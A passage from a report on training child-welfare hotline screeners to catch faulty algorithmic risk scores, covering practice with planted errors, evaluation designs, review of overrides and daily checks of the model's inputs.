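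These results carry over to hotlines only in part. A patient either has lung cancer or does not, and the novice works from the same scan as the model. The novices were learning to spot features that the model could already detect, whereas a screener has to learn to spot information the model doesn't have. The experiments also measured how well people diagnosed, not whether they caught the model's mistakes.

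Feedback can also do harm. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) is a randomized study of more than 90 novice counsellors who practised with a language model. Participants felt overwhelmed when most of their responses drew criticism, and repeated corrections of the same point frustrated them. One began to doubt their own answers because the software's alternatives seemed more well-rounded. Others, with experience of high-risk cases, rejected advice they thought unsafe. These participants' accounts show how the training can discourage people, but not how often it does.

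### Scenario training for child welfare staff

Between 2014 and 2019, the training company ShadowBox wrote 23 scenarios for child welfare investigators on themes such as domestic violence, substance use and physical abuse. It drew material from interviews with experienced practitioners in three US counties. Other experts reviewed the scenarios and gave their views on the main decisions. Staff at two agencies then discussed the scenarios once a month in small groups, each with a trained facilitator.

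ShadowBox's *Critical Thinking in Child Welfare* reports that participants' test results improved by an average of 13% over six months, from before the sessions to after them. Participants also said the scenarios were realistic and that they valued talking to colleagues.

The company that sells the training published that figure and mentions no comparison group. Some of the gain could come from taking a similar test twice, or from six months of ordinary experience. The size of the gain is also unclear. If the average first result was 60 out of 100, a 13% improvement could mean a rise of 13 percent, to about 68, or of 13 points, to 73. And the programme teaches investigators to think through safety decisions, which is related to checking a risk score but is not the same skill.

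In *Evaluating Training to Promote Critical Thinking Skills for Determining Children's Safety*, Hatton-Bowers, Pecora and colleagues studied 145 practitioners who attended a workshop and then received coaching in their own agencies. The researchers found changes in what participants knew and in how they used some kinds of assessment. Caseworkers and supervisors also talked more about their practice and less about completing lists of tasks. The researchers call the combination of workshop and coaching promising. The study did not involve a predictive model, but it supports following a workshop with coaching at work.

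### A training sequence worth trying

Gardiner, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 articles on artificial intelligence in social work and noted a need for specific training in judging the tools' output. The National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026) summarises their review. The studies described so far give an agency enough to design a course for hotline staff, but they don't provide one that has been tested.

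The course should start by explaining what the score predicts. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched 19 child welfare experts, in three teams, use a model's score in a simulated review of seven to nine cases per team. Like the DCDA, the model predicted removal within two years, and participants were unsure what to do with such a prediction. One complaint was that they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Rhema Vaithianathan, who builds these tools, co-wrote the paper that reports this criticism.

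Trainees would then work through old referrals, reading the caller's account and the file and writing down a decision with a reason before they see the score. The studies that He and colleagues review support this order. The order isn't enough by itself, because the Douglas County teams also reached a view first and then explained away scores that contradicted it. After seeing the score, trainees should name a fact about the family that could explain any disagreement between the score and their decision, and say where they would check it.

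Some of the scores should contain planted errors. A trainer can copy a real referral, change one input and run the model again. For example, the trainer might change the number of earlier referrals from four to zero, or attach a stranger's jail record to the father. The trainer knows what is wrong with these scores, so can fairly mark trainees' answers right or wrong. Some errors should make the score too high and others too low. Some should also produce a score that agrees with the obvious decision, because teams tend not to question those scores.

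Most of the scores in the practice set should be sound, or trainees will learn to reject everything. The table shows how four invented trainees might do on 30 referrals, of which 20 are scored soundly, five too low and five too high.

| Trainee's habit | Faulty scores caught | Sound scores wrongly doubted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every score | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Doubts every score | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 30 |
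| Checks only low scores | 5 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 24 of 30 |
| Checks every score against the file | 8 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 26 of 30 |

A trainee who accepts every score gets two thirds of the answers right but catches no faulty scores. One who checks only low scores gets 80% right but misses every score that was too high. Trainers should therefore report separately how many faulty scores trainees caught and how many sound scores they doubted, and split the faulty scores into those that were too high and those that were too low.

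Kawakami and colleagues sketched another exercise in their design paper, in which workers guess the score and immediately see how close they were. This could help people notice a score that doesn't fit the file, and it would correct false beliefs about what the model counts. But staff who can predict the score may change what they enter to get the score they want. Allegheny County feared this when it withheld details of the model.

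Other practice referrals would have correctly calculated scores that leave out something important, such as a parent's recovery or a recent move from another state. These have no answer key, so trainees would discuss them with experienced workers in small monthly groups like ShadowBox's. The experienced workers should do the planted-error cases too, because they also have blind spots. Facilitators would ask everyone for a checkable reason and limit criticism to one or two points per case, to avoid overwhelming people as the counselling software did.

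Staff would need refreshers, partly because the effects of the scores themselves faded in Allegheny County and the western county. A new version of a model can also make old lessons wrong, as when the AFST stopped predicting new referrals. An agency could give staff a few new practice cases every few months and a longer session whenever the developers change the model.

### How to test the training

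An agency could randomly assign half of its screeners to take the course now and the other half six months later. Before the second group starts, both groups would decide the same set of new referrals, some with planted errors.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study from another field, shows how to run such a test. Twelve experts in Taiwan rated teaching videos on ten dimensions without help, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons for the same videos. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with errors that differed from the originals by at least two points, and they used 80 unaltered scores for comparison.

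The researchers' main answer key of correct ratings took the AI's comments into account, which could favour the AI, so they made another from the experts' unaided ratings alone, leaving out the highest and lowest for each item. A hotline test needs the same precaution for referrals without a planted error. If a panel of experienced workers sees the score before agreeing on the best decision, the answer key will partly reflect the score.

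Trainees could also give probabilities for verifiable events, such as another report within six months. The Brier score measures how accurate these forecasts are by averaging (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A worker who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Wilkins and Benett (2025) used this measure with 581 social workers and 12 anonymised referrals, according to the summary by the National Children's Advocacy Center. The score suits a hotline only as a secondary measure, because a new report doesn't always mean danger.

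One county probably has too few screeners to show clearly whether training works, so several agencies would have to run the course together. Allegheny County had 21 screeners in September 2016, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned from a consulting firm. Suppose ten trained and ten untrained screeners each judge ten faulty scores, and the trained group catches 55 of its 100 while the untrained group catches 40. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain would run from about 1 point to 29. But one person's judgements are not independent of each other, so the true interval is wider and may well include zero.

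Catching planted errors is also only a step towards better decisions. Allegheny County (2024) lists the main aims of the AFST as missing fewer of the conditions that can lead to maltreatment, making fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and getting screeners to use data more consistently. A field trial of training should measure missed children and needless investigations. Consistency alone is a poor measure, because screeners can all make the same mistake. Hospital visits would be better evidence of safety, but even with 4,681 children, the Colorado trial found a barely significant effect of the score, and a training course is likely to have a smaller effect.

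### Where explanations help and where they fail

Developers often respond to workers' confusion by adding an explanation to the screen, such as a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score most. This could expose some faults, including the AFST's false zeros.

The list can't show facts missing from the model's data, though. If a family's records are in another state, the list will show "no earlier referrals". It may even make the score more convincing, because every line matches the local database.

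Some displays have not helped their users much. The AFST originally showed its score on a picture of a thermometer, which made the number easier to see but didn't explain it. In the survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, 38% of call screeners had no opinion of the thermometer, and 70% of the rest said it helped to a limited degree or not at all. If these figures come from the first survey, which had 16 respondents, the 70% represents about seven of the ten screeners who had an opinion.

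In the simulated review for *Sibyl*, participants worried that a model might prevent critical thinking. The project also rejected a display of similar past cases because it seemed likely to bias decisions. The experts did not need help understanding the consequences of their screening decisions, and they had no intention of handing that judgement to an algorithm.

Kawakami and colleagues argue in their design paper that an explanation read in a few seconds can't replace practice. They recommend deciding first what workers should be able to do, then how to tell whether they can do it, and only then what to put on the screen. For a hotline, one such ability is recognising the cases in which the model is less reliable. The researchers did not plan to develop full training for the AFST, partly because they expected that talking to workers would reveal a need for quite different tools. That remains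 possible, and if staff mostly need a quick summary of the family's history, a better summary may help more than a better explanation of the score.

### Records, time and new roles

Training can't help a screener who has no way to look up the facts. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024) examines two county agencies that were introducing screening algorithms. Practitioners and leaders there said their view of a tool's usefulness depended on how the agency had introduced it, how complex the tool was, how people communicated inside the agency and what each person's role was.

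The agency must first give screeners access to the records behind the score. Allegheny County's staff had this access, and it probably helped them compensate for false zeros. Before the AFST's launch, however, some screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they searched the county's combined records for nearly every report, while others said they did so less than half the time. Several had also found wrong or outdated entries, such as a family's old address. Staff therefore need to know how to open the records and which ones are reliable.

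Screeners typically needed 10 to 15 minutes to search the combined records, but several reported taking an hour or more, and sometimes several hours, for families with a long history. These families are the most likely to get high scores, so the scores that most need careful checking also take the longest to check. After the launch, screeners complained that the tool was slow and sometimes timed out, which would discourage them from correcting a name and running the tool again.

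An agency can estimate how much staff time the checks will take. In Allegheny County's intake office, spending ten extra minutes on each of the day's 80 or more decisions would add over 13 hours of work, nearly a full day for two people. An agency without that much staff time could reserve the longer search for cases whose scores seem inconsistent with the file and for a random sample of the rest.

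Before the launch, call screeners collected information and supervisors made the decisions. Afterwards, screeners rated each referral for risk and safety, ran the tool and recommended a decision, which a supervisor then approved or changed. Staff therefore had to learn a new tool and a new responsibility at the same time. Supervisors need the training as much as screeners do, because a screener who spots a false alarm still has to persuade a supervisor.

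### Overrides and accepted scores

Some of Allegheny County's workers felt pressure not to disagree with the AFST too often. Training won't help if workers see an error and let it stand. Managers can reduce that pressure by judging the reason for each override rather than counting overrides. If a screener wrote down a relevant fact and its source, the decision was reasonable at the time, and managers should say so even if the child later came to harm. By the same standard, they should treat accepting a faulty score without opening the file as a poor decision, even if no harm followed.

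Reviewing only the overrides would miss many of the errors. Suppose 50 of an agency's 1,000 scores in a month are faulty, and staff override 20 of them and accept the other 30. A manager who reads every override note can find at most 20 of the 50 faults. Staff would also learn that they can avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the score. A better plan is to review random samples of overrides and of accepted scores, both high and low, using the same questions for each sample.

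These reviews could supply some of the feedback that experience doesn't. Every few months, the agency could show each screener what happened to a sample of the referrals they handled, including any closed referral that was followed by a new report. It should present the results in groups, because one bad outcome after a low score proves little. Some of the closed referrals will still have no known outcome unless the agency investigates a few of them at random.

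### Reporting faults and watching the inputs

Screeners often suspect an error before anyone else does. Most of the 18 who answered Hornby Zeller Associates' second survey, in spring 2017, had doubted some scores. Every screener surveyed felt adequately prepared to use the tool, yet the false zeros continued for almost two more years. Screeners can evidently feel prepared to use a tool without being equipped to find its faults, and it is hard to diagnose a fault from doubts scattered among 18 people.

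A reporting route would collect those doubts in one place. The screener should be able to flag a score in a few seconds, and a technician should compare the model's inputs with the source records. The technician should then tell the screener whether the inputs were wrong, the inputs were correct and the score worked as designed, or nobody could tell. If technicians only defend the score, people will stop reporting. The consultants also recommended that the county document technical problems and their solutions as they arose, which would let staff see whether a new complaint resembles an old one.

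The agency should use software to check the model's inputs every day rather than rely on screeners alone. Suppose an agency scores 400 referrals a week, and about 30% of the families normally have no earlier referral. From chance alone, that share would usually vary between about 25% and 35% from week to week. If it jumps to 45%, a database query has probably failed.

This check could miss a smaller fault. If the software wrongly erased the referral history of 2% of families, the share would rise only to 32%, which is within the normal range. The AFST's fault may have been similarly hard to see in the averages because most scores were correct or close to it. To find such faults, a technician could recalculate 50 randomly chosen scores a week from the source records. If 2% of scores were wrong, the technician would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98% chance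 within four weeks. The agency would then need to tell staff the same day and review the referrals they had already closed with the wrong scores.
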